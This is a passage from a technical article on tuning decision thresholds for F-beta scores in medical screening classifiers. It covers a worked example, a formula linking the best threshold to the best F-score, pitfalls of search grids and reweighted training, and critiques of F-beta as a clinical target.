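3. Set the threshold at the highest score. Count the flagged patients and the cases among them, and calculate F-beta.
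4. Lower the threshold to the next distinct score, update the two counts and calculate F-beta again. Continue to the bottom of the list.
5. Keep the threshold with the highest F-beta.
6. Freeze it, and measure the model and threshold together on the test set.

There is no need to try thresholds between two neighbouring scores. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classifying rare classes, points out that the flagged group does not change there, so F1 doesn't either. The same is true of the F-beta score for any beta.

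Many developers try only a fixed list of thresholds, which can miss the best one. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), the developers of a tool for kidney specialists and obstetricians tried 200 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and kept the one with the highest F-beta on the validation set. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a program that looks for aortic valves with two flaps instead of three on heart ultrasound. Its developers tried thresholds in steps of 0.001 and chose the one with the highest F1. When several tied, they took the lowest, because the program is meant for screening and a lower threshold favours recall.

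Both teams calibrated their scores before searching for a threshold. The usual calibration methods stretch or shift the scores without changing their order, so a search that tries every distinct score flags the same validation patients with or without calibration. Calibration does let a developer check the threshold against the formula derived below.

The Python library scikit-learn automates the search with TunedThresholdClassifierCV, which uses five-fold cross-validation by default. It splits the data into five parts with the same share of cases, trains the model on four, and tries thresholds on the fifth. It repeats this until it has tested thresholds on each part once, then picks the threshold with the best average result. Every patient's data therefore helps to choose the threshold, and each patient's score comes from a model trained without that patient's data. A developer who already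 has a trained model can skip the cross-validation and supply a new validation set.

By default, the tool maximises balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. This is in effect the rule Wienholt and colleagues used for chest X-rays. It could mislead a screening programme because it produces a great many false alarms when a disease is rare.

### A worked example

Suppose a simpler classifier screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and gives only seven different scores. The scores are calibrated, so half of the people who score 0.50 have the disease. Each row of the table shows one group of people with the same score, followed by the results of setting the threshold at that score:

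| Score | People | Cases | Total flagged | Total cases found | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 24 | 0.545 | 0.369 | 0.279 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 44 | 0.579 | 0.518 | 0.468 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 150 | 64 | 0.457 | 0.512 | 0.582 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 15 | 300 | 79 | 0.304 | 0.395 | 0.564 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 500 | 89 | 0.212 | 0.297 | 0.494 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 94 | 0.115 | 0.171 | 0.336 |
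| Near 0 | 9,000 | 6 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.048 |

F0.5 and F1 are highest when the programme flags everyone who scores 0.50 or more. It then flags 70 people and finds 44 cases, for a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.44. F2 is highest at a threshold of 0.25, where the programme flags 150 people and finds 64 cases, for a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.64. If the programme maximised balanced accuracy instead, it would flag at least 500 people.

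F1 is almost tied, at 0.518 against 0.512. If one more of the 80 people who score 0.25 had the disease, F1 would be highest at 0.25 instead, and the programme would flag more than twice as many people. Two validation sets with 100 cases each can easily differ by that much.

F-beta also depends on which outcome counts as positive. The example counts disease as positive, but someone building a programme to clear healthy people might count "healthy" as positive. The highest F1 would then come from flagging only the 30 people who score 0.80, and the programme would find 24 cases instead of 44 with the same model and beta. The scikit-learn documentation warns developers to check which label the tool treats as positive.

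### A formula for the best threshold

When scores are calibrated, there is a simple relationship between the best threshold, t*, and the highest F-beta score that any threshold achieves, F*:

t* = F* / (1 + b²)

This follows from what happens to F as we flag people one at a time from the top of the sorted list. Flagging a person whose probability of disease is s adds, on average, (1 + b²) × s to the top of the fraction in the count formula for F, and 1 to the bottom. This raises F if the ratio of the two additions is larger than F, which means s > F / (1 + b²). s falls further down the list, and once it drops below F / (1 + b²), each new flag lowers F. The best place to stop is therefore where s equals F* / (1 + b²).

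The formula matches the search in the worked example for all three values of beta:

| Beta | Best F | Threshold from the formula | Lowest score flagged | Highest score not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.579 / 1.25 = 0.463 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.518 | 0.518 / 2 = 0.259 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.582 | 0.582 / 5 = 0.116 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

It also explains the near-tie for F1, since 0.25 is just below 0.259. The search would return a threshold of 0.50, because no one in the validation set scores between 0.25 and 0.50. Thresholds of 0.259 and 0.50 flag the same 70 people, but only 0.259 would flag a future patient who scored 0.40.

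Since F cannot exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated scores cannot exceed 1 / (1 + b²). This limit is 0.8 for F0.5, 0.5 for F1 and 0.2 for F2. If a search for the highest F2 returns a threshold of 0.35, either the scores are not calibrated or the validation set is too small to give a reliable threshold.

### Proofs and conditions

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the result for F1 by a route that also covers scores that are not probabilities. Take a small group of patients with the same score, of whom a have the disease and h do not. Keep the decisions about everyone else fixed, and let TP, FP and FN be the counts among those other patients. The two options for the group give:

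- if the program flags the group, F1 = 2(TP + a) / (2(TP + a) + FP + h + FN)
- if it does not, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + a)

For a very small group, the first value is at least as large as the second when

a / h ≥ TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The right-hand side is the Jaccard index, the share of patients correctly flagged among all who are flagged, ill or both. In the worked example, the best F1 threshold gives 44 / (44 + 26 + 56) = 0.349. The people who score 0.25 include 20 cases and 60 healthy people, a ratio of 0.333, so flagging them would lower F1. The proof so far doesn't need calibrated scores. If the scores are calibrated, a / h equals s / (1 − s), and solving for s gives s ≥ TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is half of F1.

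Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, proved the result for every beta. (He leaves the factor 1 + b² out of his definition of F, so in his version the best threshold simply equals the best score.) He also gave an equation that determines the threshold from calibrated scores alone:

b² × t × (expected number of cases) = sum of (score − t) over everyone who scores above t

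For F2 in the worked example, both sides equal about 46.5 at t = 0.116. The expected number of cases is the sum of all the scores, so a hospital could in principle find its threshold using patients whose diagnoses are unknown. But the result is only as good as the calibration, and Chzhen found that estimating the probabilities is the harder part of the problem.

A single threshold, as assumed so far, is the best rule for maximising F-beta, though this is not obvious because F-beta is not a sum over patients. In the count formula, fixing the number of flagged people fixes the denominator. F-beta is then highest when the flagged group contains as many cases as possible, which on average means flagging the people with the highest probabilities. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, proved that no classifier has a higher F-beta than the best threshold on the true probability,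 and that any score that ranks patients in the same order works equally well. They published only the main step of the first proof, and Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, supplied a complete one.

Real models do not rank patients perfectly. In *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) showed that adding a threshold to a model trained to treat missed cases and false alarms alike may not reach the best F-beta that type of model could achieve. They suggest training many versions, each with a different relative penalty for the two errors, and keeping the one with the highest F-beta on the validation set. In their experiments, these versions still needed a threshold search.

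Ye and colleagues also studied a method that sets no threshold in advance. It takes a whole batch of new patients, uses their predicted probabilities to calculate the expected F-beta from flagging the top one, the top two and so on, and flags the number that gives the highest value. On large batches with an accurate model, this gives almost the same result as searching for a threshold on labelled data. In the experiments, the threshold search was more robust when the model was wrong, and the batch method did better on rare classes when the model was good. A clinic that has to answer each patient as they come in can't use the batch method.

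### Does the formula hold for real scores?

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) tested the rule on a program that labels sentences with the human values they express. The best average F1 was 0.335, so the formula predicts a threshold of about 0.17, but the search chose thresholds between 0.23 and 0.29 because the scores were poorly calibrated. Only 18% to 20% of the sentences with scores in that range expressed the value in question, so in terms of actual frequencies the chosen thresholds roughly matched the predicted 17%.

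Credit card fraud, which is about as rare as many cancers in screening, provides two more checks of the formula. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tuned thresholds for F1 on a public collection of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.859 with an average threshold of 0.42, close to the 0.43 the formula gives. The threshold varied a lot between the five rounds, so the close match may be partly luck. A logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.767, for which the formula gives 0.38, but its average threshold was 0.12, probably because its scores greatly understated the risk of fraud.

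Musayev also measured how much the search improves on the default threshold of 0.5. Tuning did nothing for the random forest on the fraud data, because the best threshold was already close to 0.5. Across 45 other tasks and four types of model, it raised F1 by 0.059 on average. It helped in 138 of 180 combinations of task and model, and hurt in 31. The gain depended on how rare the positive class was:

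| Negatives per positive | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | −0.009 |
| 5 to 15 | +0.045 |
| 15 to 40 | +0.120 |
| 40 to 100 | +0.100 |
| More than 100 | +0.045 |

Most screening programmes fall in the last two rows. Musayev suggests that the gain shrinks for very rare classes because the validation data contain too few positives to locate the best threshold reliably. The results may not carry over to medicine, since 30 of the 45 tasks used artificial data and most of the others involved handwritten digits.

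Calibration error did not predict which models would benefit from tuning (the correlation was −0.09), although Musayev had expected that it might. This may be because good calibration does not make 0.5 the right threshold for F1. Under the formula, a perfectly calibrated model with a best F1 of 0.50 needs a threshold of 0.25.

### Beta does not fix the trade-off between errors

Using a threshold of t means accepting up to (1 − t) / t false alarms to find one more case. In the worked example, F2 is highest at t = 0.116, so maximising it means accepting up to about 7.6 false alarms per extra case. This ratio is not in the definition of F2, but it follows from a result by Puthiya Parambath and colleagues. They showed that maximising F-beta gives the same result as minimising a weighted total of errors, where each missed case has weight 1 + b² − F* and each false alarm has weight F*. Here the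 weights are 4.42 and 0.58, and their ratio is 7.6.

Both costs depend on F*, which nobody knows until the search is finished. The same beta therefore implies different trade-offs for different models:

| Best F the model can reach | F1: threshold | F1: false alarms accepted per extra case | F2: threshold | F2: false alarms accepted per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 4 |
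| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 0.06 | 15.7 |

Maximising an F-beta score accepts more false alarms for each extra case found when the model is worse. This makes little sense for patients, because a needless biopsy does not become less harmful when the classifier gets worse. Even F1, which people often describe as giving precision and recall equal weight, gives one missed case the same weight as one false alarm only if the model is perfect.

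Christen and colleagues point out that the weights F1 gives to precision and recall change with the threshold, although beta stays at 1. F1 can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average in which the weight on recall is P / (P + R). In the worked example, that weight falls from 0.59 at a threshold of 0.50 to 0.40 at a threshold of 0.25.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* presents its F-beta search as a way to fit the threshold to the clinical costs of the two errors, but this is true only in the loose sense that a higher beta never raises the threshold. Suppose a clinic accepts 9 false alarms per extra case, and so wants to flag everyone who scores 0.10 or more. In the worked example, any beta between about 2.2 and 3.6 would produce that result, but the popular choice of 2 would not. The clinic could find this range only from the table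 of results, and with that table and calibrated scores it could set the threshold at 0.10 directly.

### The same patient in a different group

The decision about one patient also depends on who else is in the group. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a patient whose probability of disease is 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the group, maximising F1 means flagging the patient, because flagging nobody gives an F1 of 0. If everyone else in a large group has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the patient is not flagged.

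The same thing can happen in the worked example if a separate clinic for high-risk families has already taken the 70 people who score 0.50 or more. That leaves the programme with 9,930 people, 56 of whom have the disease. The best F1 is now 0.294, which comes from flagging the 80 people who score 0.25, and the threshold from the formula drops from 0.259 to 0.147. Those 80 people would not have been flagged before. Their risk is still 25% and the follow-up test is as dangerous as before, so a threshold based on benefit and harm would have stayed the same.

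If a programme keeps its threshold fixed, its validation set therefore has to resemble the people the programme will screen, both in prevalence and in the full distribution of their risks.

### A model with no information

An uninformative classifier gives everyone the same score, which equals the prevalence if the score is calibrated. Lipton and colleagues proved that flagging everyone maximises the expected F1 of such a classifier, however rare the disease. By the threshold formula, flagging another person raises the expected F1 if their score exceeds half the current F1. As long as anyone has the disease, the prevalence is above that level however many people have already been flagged, so flagging another person always helps. The same argument works for any beta.

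In the glaucoma example from the first section, MedGemma did no better than guessing, so maximising the expected F1 would mean referring practically every patient. With a small validation set, a search might instead pick a very high threshold, because a few patients with glaucoma can get the highest scores by chance and produce the best F1 there.

Lipton and colleagues found a real case of mass flagging in a program that labels medical articles. It chose from 26,853 subject terms, using only titles and abstracts, and had a separate threshold for each term. To save computing time, the researchers had compressed the word data, which can erase very rare words, and those may be the only clue to a rare subject. They then set the thresholds to maximise macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of all the terms. These are some of the terms the program assigned most often:

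| Term | Articles labelled | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |

Each threshold is half of the best F1, as the formula requires. The program labelled almost as many articles "Platypus" as "Adult", and it assigned several such rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. An F1 of 0.00047 would clearly have been unacceptable if "Platypus" were the only term, but it barely affected the average over thousands of terms.

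A medical program that looks for many findings on one image could fail in the same way if its developers tune a threshold for each finding and report only the average F1. They can catch the problem by comparing each finding's F1 with 2π / (1 + π), the F1 that *RUBRIC* gives for flagging everyone, where π is the prevalence in the validation set. A useless model is easy to spot at a prevalence of 1%, where this value is 0.02, but harder to spot at 50%, where it is 0.67.

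## How the search range and grid change the chosen threshold

A search over a grid, or fixed list of thresholds, covers only the range between the lowest and highest values in the list. If the best threshold lies outside that range, the search returns the best value inside it, usually without warning. This problem, commonly called clipping, can cause a screening programme to miss many cases or raise many false alarms.

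### Ranges in papers and software

Medical papers often search wide ranges. *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES*, which uses US health survey data, tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the highest F1. Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, searched the same range in steps of 0.005 to maximise F2 for models that detect malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. *Structure-aware graph learning predicts RNA editability across tissues and species*, a biology paper rather than a screening study, tried 33 thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. *Optimizing Decision Boundaries*, a lesson for clinical laboratories, searches from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01.

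Software defaults vary more. In R, tidymodels' *threshold_perf* tries 21 evenly spaced values from 0.5 to 1.0 unless the user supplies others. A similar R function, described in caret's *Generate Data to Choose a Probability Threshold*, has no default, so the user has to choose the range. In Python, scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* tries 100 thresholds by default. According to hwm's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._scorer*, a copy of the library's code, these are evenly spaced from the lowest predicted score to the highest, so the range depends on the data.

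### Which optima each range excludes

For calibrated scores, the best threshold is the highest achievable F-beta score divided by 1 + b². Each range therefore excludes the best threshold for any model whose best score falls in certain bands:

| Range tried | F0.5 optimum excluded if best F0.5 is | F1 optimum excluded if best F1 is | F2 optimum excluded if best F2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 | below 0.625 | below 1 | any value |
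| 0.3 to 0.7 | below 0.375 or above 0.875 | below 0.6 | any value |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | below 0.125 | below 0.2 | below 0.5 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | below 0.063 | below 0.1 | below 0.25 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | below 0.013 | below 0.02 | below 0.05 |

The threshold that maximises F2 for a calibrated model is never above 0.2, so a search range of 0.3 to 0.7 always excludes it. The default range in R excludes both this threshold and the one that maximises F1 for any imperfect model.

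In the worked example of 10,000 people with seven distinct scores, the best F2 is 0.582, at a threshold of 0.25. If the search starts at 0.3, the highest available F2 is 0.468, which comes from flagging the 70 people who score 0.50 or more. The programme then finds 44 cases instead of 64. It also raises 26 false alarms instead of 86, but a developer who chose F2 had already judged those 20 cases to be worth 60 more false alarms.

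For F1, a threshold of 0.30 happens to flag the same 70 people as the formula's 0.259, but it would not flag a future patient who scored 0.28.

Even a search that starts at 0.1 can miss the best threshold. Epic's newer sepsis model had an F2 between 0.35 and 0.48 at the thresholds where it found 60% of cases. Unless another threshold gave a clearly higher F2, a calibrated model of that quality would have its F2 optimum below 0.1. The best threshold can be lower still for targets other than F2. In a scikit-learn user guide example based on an insurance company's costs, it is about 0.02. MedGemma needed a threshold of 0.005 to recognise normal chest X-rays, which even a search starting at 0.01 would miss.

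### Reweighted training raises the scores

The opposite failure comes from a common way of training classifiers for rare diseases. When healthy people far outnumber the sick, a developer may give each case more weight in training so that the cases have enough influence on the model. In the worked example there are 99 healthy people for each case. If each case counts 99 times, the two groups carry equal weight, and the model learns the probabilities that would hold if half of all people were ill.

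This multiplies the odds of disease, s / (1 − s), by 99. A person whose true risk is 10% has odds of 1 to 9. After reweighting they are 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, which is a score of 11 / 12 = 0.92. In general, a calibrated score s becomes

99s / (99s + 1 − s)

Applied to the worked example, the formula gives:

| True risk | Score after reweighting | Total flagged | Total cases found | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
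| 0.80 | 0.997 | 30 | 24 | 0.545 |
| 0.50 | 0.990 | 70 | 44 | 0.579 |
| 0.25 | 0.971 | 150 | 64 | 0.457 |
| 0.10 | 0.917 | 300 | 79 | 0.304 |
| 0.05 | 0.839 | 500 | 89 | 0.212 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 1,000 | 94 | 0.115 |
| Near 0 | 0.06 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.012 |

The patients are ranked in the same order as before, so the same F0.5 scores are still possible. But the four highest groups now all score above 0.9, so every threshold in a search that stops at 0.9 flags all 300 of those people. The best F0.5 the search can find is 0.304 instead of 0.579, with 221 false alarms instead of 26. The best F1 falls from 0.518 to 0.395, while the best F2 falls only from 0.582 to 0.564.

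With calibrated scores, a search range of 0.1 to 0.9 would have contained the best thresholds for F0.5, F1 and F2. With reweighted scores, the formula gives best thresholds of 0.988 for F0.5, 0.972 for F1 and 0.929 for F2, all outside that range. After reweighting, the default threshold of 0.5 flags everyone whose true risk is at least 1%, the prevalence, instead of at least 50%.

Dividing the odds by 99 before the search undoes the change. Real models follow the formula only roughly, because training usually stops early and penalises extreme weights. It is therefore safer to recalibrate the scores on new patients or to use a search that depends only on the order of the scores.

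Ahmed.K and Masood (2026), in *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk*, seem to have run into this problem. Their model predicts which hospital patients with diabetes will be readmitted within 30 days. About 11% were readmitted, and each readmission was given a weight of 7.96 in training. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.02 to 0.50 and chose 0.50, the highest value they tried. They also preferred it because it is the standard default.

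On the test set, the model had a recall of 0.60, a precision of 0.18 and an F1 of 0.282. Only 18% of the patients who scored 0.50 or more were readmitted, whereas calibrated scores would imply at least 50%. The paper describes the calibration as generally good, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If the weighting multiplied the odds by 7.96, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a true risk of about 11%, so every threshold searched was at or below the average patient's risk. The best F1 must be at least 0.282, which puts the best threshold at a true risk of at least 14%, or a score of about 0.57, higher than any threshold tried. Because the model's AUROC was only 0.686, a wider search would probably have gained little F1, but the model might have flagged noticeably fewer patients than the roughly one third it flags now.

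### Signs of a clipped search

A chosen threshold at one end of the search range is the most obvious sign that the range limited the choice. Dehbi and colleagues tested two neural networks and the average of their scores. The chosen thresholds were 0.245 for one network and 0.135 for the average, both well inside the range. For the deeper network, the chosen threshold was 0.050, the lowest of the 181 values searched.

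That threshold did what the researchers wanted. On 4,134 test images, half of them with parasites, the network missed 61 infected cells instead of the 177 it missed at 0.5, while false alarms rose from 34 to 173. But 0.050 is only the best value that the search could reach, and the true F2 optimum may be lower. The scores were also clearly not calibrated. Of the cells that scored between 0.05 and 0.5, about 45% were infected, which calibrated scores would allow only if nearly all of them were close to 0.5. Calibrated scores would have put the optimum near 0.96 / 5 = 0.19, so a lower limit of 0.05 must have looked generous. The lost F2 is probably small, since the network already scored 0.960, but a few of the 61 missed cells might have been within reach. (These are images of cells, not patients, and a real blood sample contains a much smaller share of infected cells.)

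A curve that is still rising at the limit of the search range is another sign that the range may be too narrow. It is more reliable than the chosen threshold alone, since random bumps can put the highest point a step or two inside the range. In an example from the tidymodels documentation, sensitivity + specificity − 1 is calculated at five thresholds and falls steadily from 0.539 at 0.5 to 0.226 at 0.9. The best threshold is very likely below 0.5, outside the tested range.

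Sometimes neither sign appears. In the worked example, F2 is the same at every threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 because no one scores in between. A search from 0.3 to 0.7 that breaks ties in favour of the highest threshold would return 0.50, the middle of the range. Dividing the best F-beta found by 1 + b² would expose the problem. Here it gives 0.468 / 5 = 0.094. The true best F2 is between 0.468 and 1, so the best threshold for calibrated scores must lie between 0.094 and 0.2, which is entirely below the search range.

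The remedy is to widen the range and search again, which takes seconds because the model does not need retraining.

### Step size and bunched scores

The same step in the threshold changes the trade-off between errors more when the threshold is low. Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the number of false alarms that a programme accepts per extra case from 0.8 to 1. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 raises that number from 9 to 19, and a grid with steps of 0.05 tests no thresholds in between. For a rare disease, the threshold often has to be chosen in this range. A grid of 0.50, 0.33, 0.20, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03 roughly doubles the accepted false alarms at each step and covers low thresholds better with only six values. A finer grid can use the same principle.

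A very coarse grid can miss the optimum even when it covers a wide range. *Can smoking history, peripheral inflammation, and nutritional status discriminate Parkinson's disease?* compared thresholds of 0, 30, 60, 90 and 100% on its training data, in which 52% of people had the disease. F1 was highest at 30%, at 0.740, which the paper calls the optimal performance. Sensitivity there was 94.8% but specificity only 33.0%, and flagging everyone would have given an F1 of 0.685. At 60%, sensitivity was 53.3% and specificity 87.7%. For calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. Since that F1 is at least 0.740, the best threshold lies between 37% and 50%, where the grid had no values.

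A fixed grid can be too coarse where scores are bunched together, and this is easy to miss. After reweighting, the top three groups in the worked example score 0.971, 0.990 and 0.997, and a grid that ends at 0.95 cannot separate them. A grid with steps of 0.01 up to 0.99 would find the best F0.5. At the low end of the scale, 9,300 of the 10,000 people in the first section's example score below 0.02, where a grid with steps of 0.01 has almost no thresholds.

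Fitting the search range to the data helps only partly. The documentation for Pentaho's data analysis software describes a threshold tool that can rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This works well if every score lies between 0.02 and 0.08, but a single patient who scores 0.9 removes most of the benefit. The 100 evenly spaced thresholds in scikit-learn have the same weakness, although users can supply their own list.

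Trying every distinct score avoids all of this, since the result depends only on the order of the patients.

Quantiles, which place thresholds at fixed shares of the patients, also do not depend on the scale of the scores, but they are too coarse for rare diseases unless the steps are much smaller than the prevalence, at least among the highest scores. With steps of 1% in the worked example, the available thresholds flag 30, 150, 300 or more people, and none flags exactly the top 70, the best group for F1 and F0.5. The highest F0.5 then comes from flagging 30 people, which finds 24 cases instead of 44.

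### Ties and plateaus

F-beta stays constant as the threshold moves between two neighbouring validation scores, so a fine grid often contains many equally good thresholds. In the worked example, every threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.25 gives the best F2. These thresholds all flag the same 150 validation patients, but only those at or below 0.15 would flag a future patient who scored 0.15.

Researchers break such ties in opposite ways. The developers of the heart valve program in the previous section took the lowest tied threshold. Dehbi and colleagues took the one with the highest sensitivity and, if sensitivity was also tied, the highest threshold. On a grid with steps of 0.005, the first rule would give 0.105 in the worked example and the second 0.25. Sometimes the tie rule is an unintended result of how the code is written. The lesson in *Optimizing Decision Boundaries* sorts the results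 and takes the first row, which in practice means the lowest tied threshold.

A search over observed scores also breaks ties implicitly, because it returns the lowest score among the people flagged, which is the highest threshold on the plateau. If the scores are calibrated, the formula's threshold, 0.116 for F2, is a better choice for future patients.

### Reasons to keep limits

Unlimited searches can also go wrong, because a few patients at the top of the ranking may determine the result. Lipton and colleagues describe this as a winner's curse. Suppose a model gives random scores to 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the disease. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.02. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 highest scorers has the disease. If so, flagging everyone who scores at least as high as that person gives an F1 of at least 0.033. The search will then select a high threshold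 that misses almost all new patients with the disease.

Good models can fail in the same way on very rare conditions. *CODE-II* covers 66 diagnoses in a large collection of heart tracings (ECGs) and uses the thresholds that maximise F1 on a validation set. For three diagnoses, including multifocal atrial tachycardia, a fast and irregular heartbeat, those thresholds gave a precision and recall of zero on the test set. Thresholds chosen by the sum of sensitivity and specificity were several orders of magnitude lower and did find some cases. But across all 66 diagnoses, they gave a precision of 0.228 and an F1 of 0.368, which was lower than with the original thresholds.

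An upper limit on the threshold could prevent such failures. For calibrated scores, 1 / (1 + b²) is a natural limit because the true optimal threshold never exceeds it. But it gives little protection if all the scores for a rare diagnosis are tiny. For example, a threshold of 0.4 is below the F1 limit of 0.5 but would still flag nobody. Requiring a minimum number of true cases among the flagged validation patients is a more direct safeguard, since it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

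A search range can also express a medical judgement, like the 5% to 40% that clinicians would accept for advanced ovarian surgery. Suppose a screening clinic would always accept 4 false alarms to find one more case, but never more than 19. For calibrated scores, that gives a range of 0.05 to 0.20. In the worked example, the search for the highest F2 still flags the 150 people with the highest scores. The search for the highest F1 now flags the same 150 instead of the top 70, and F1 drops from 0.518 to 0.512. The threshold is at or near the upper limit, which would normally be a sign of clipping, but here the limit is meant to change the result. Flagging the 80 people who score 0.25 produces only 3 false alarms per case found, which the clinic would always accept.

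When the threshold is restricted to such a range, a search over observed scores must also try the upper limit. In the worked example, the only scores between 0.05 and 0.20 are 0.05 and 0.10, and trying just those two gives an F2 of at most 0.564. The best F2 in the range, 0.582, requires a threshold above 0.10, such as 0.20.

Some developers set minimum values for precision and recall instead of limiting the threshold. *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models* set targets of at least 0.80 for precision and 0.85 for recall when choosing thresholds on validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.323 to 0.485 over five splits of the data. On the test data, precision and recall each met their targets in three splits, but only one split met both. Such targets are hard to guarantee with 51 to 63 positive cases per split, but a clinician can understand and dispute them whatever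 the scale of the scores.

A threshold can also be chosen without a search range. Goldiş, Vasii and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoPharm aggregated risk score (PARS)*, fixed a threshold of 0.30 in advance for a program that flags risky drug combinations in psychiatric patients. They used searches on the training data only as a check.

### Habit or judgement

If the scores are calibrated, a search range of 0.3 to 0.7 means that a programme will never accept more than 2.3 false alarms to find one more case. Few screening programmes would agree to that, and people who write 0.3 into a script probably don't intend it. Converting the limits to false alarms per extra case, (1 − t) / t, is a quick way to check whether a range was chosen deliberately or copied from another script. The formula requires calibrated scores. In the reweighted version of the worked example, where the scores are not calibrated,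 the clinic's range of 0.05 to 0.20 becomes 0.84 to 0.96.

Papers often leave out the details of the search range and grid that a reader would need to check their effect on the chosen threshold. *Explainable machine learning for predicting coronary heart disease risk* describes its search as covering "a clinically relevant range" but does not give the limits there, so a reader of that description cannot judge whether the range was relevant. *How Much Does Fusion Design Matter?*, a study of traffic data, acknowledges that others cannot reproduce its thresholds exactly because the record of its grid is missing.

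A useful report gives the limits and the reason for them, the step size or the list of candidates, the tie rule, and whether the scores are calibrated or come from reweighted training. Dehbi and colleagues supply most of this, so readers can see the clipping in their deeper network. Reporting the result of an unlimited search next to the chosen one also helps. The screening clinic that searched thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20 for the highest F1 would report that the limits lowered F1 from 0.518 to 0.512 and that the programme found 64 cases instead of 44, with 86 false alarms instead of 26.

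## Is F-beta the right target? Net benefit, fixed sensitivity and other rules

Searching every score in the validation set reliably finds the threshold with the highest F-beta, but whether that threshold is good for patients depends on what F-beta measures. Medical researchers adopted the score quickly. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports fewer than 100 PubMed records mentioning "F score" or "F1-score" for 2013 and nearly 3,000 for 2023. Few of these researchers seem to have chosen a beta, since a search for "F1 score" returned 13,531 records, against 88 for "F2 score" and 2 for "F3 score".

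Over the same years, statisticians who study clinical prediction have argued against the F-beta score. Van Calster and colleagues make the fullest version of this case in their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (The Lancet Digital Health, December 2025).

### The objections

Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 performance measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, meaning that no wrong model scores better on average than the correct probabilities. It should also either describe statistical quality alone or weigh the consequences of errors correctly. Seventeen measures met both requirements, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

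Van Calster and colleagues criticize F1 partly because its formula leaves out true negatives. This matters less than it sounds within a single group of patients. Every healthy person is either a false positive or a true negative, so the number of false positives determines the number of true negatives. The formula for net benefit, which they recommend, also leaves out true negatives.

The omission does matter when deciding whether to use a test at all. Assel and Vickers imagine a cancer that affects 0.1% of people, doctors who would do at most 20 biopsies to find one case, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 10,000 people, the test would flag about 1,007 and find 8 cancers, or 126 biopsies per cancer, so the doctors should not use it. (The paper's counts for this example don't match those rates, but its conclusion holds.) But flagging nobody has an F-beta of 0, so any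 test that finds a single cancer scores higher than using no test.

F1 also depends on which class is labelled positive, and swapping the labels in the worked example changed the chosen threshold. Some critics object to this, but the objection is weak in screening, where disease is the obvious positive class.

### How a wrong model can outscore the correct one

The worked example of 10,000 people with seven distinct scores illustrates properness. Suppose a clinic accepts up to 15 false alarms to find one more case, so it flags everyone whose risk is at least 1/16, or 0.0625. With the correct probabilities, it flags the 300 people who score 0.10 or more, and F2 is 0.564.

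Suppose a faulty model halves every probability. People whose true risk is 0.10 score 0.05 and drop below the threshold, while those at 0.25 score 0.125 and stay above it. The clinic flags only 150 people. F2 rises to 0.582 and F1 rises from 0.395 to 0.512, although the clinic now misses 15 cases that it considered worth the false positives needed to find them.

The Brier score penalizes this fault. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), so lower is better, and halving the probabilities raises it from 0.0064 to 0.0073. It is strictly proper because only the correct probabilities give the lowest expected score. Measures based on one decision threshold can be proper without being strictly so. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that they depend only on which side of the threshold each probability falls, so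 errors that leave everyone on the same side don't change them.

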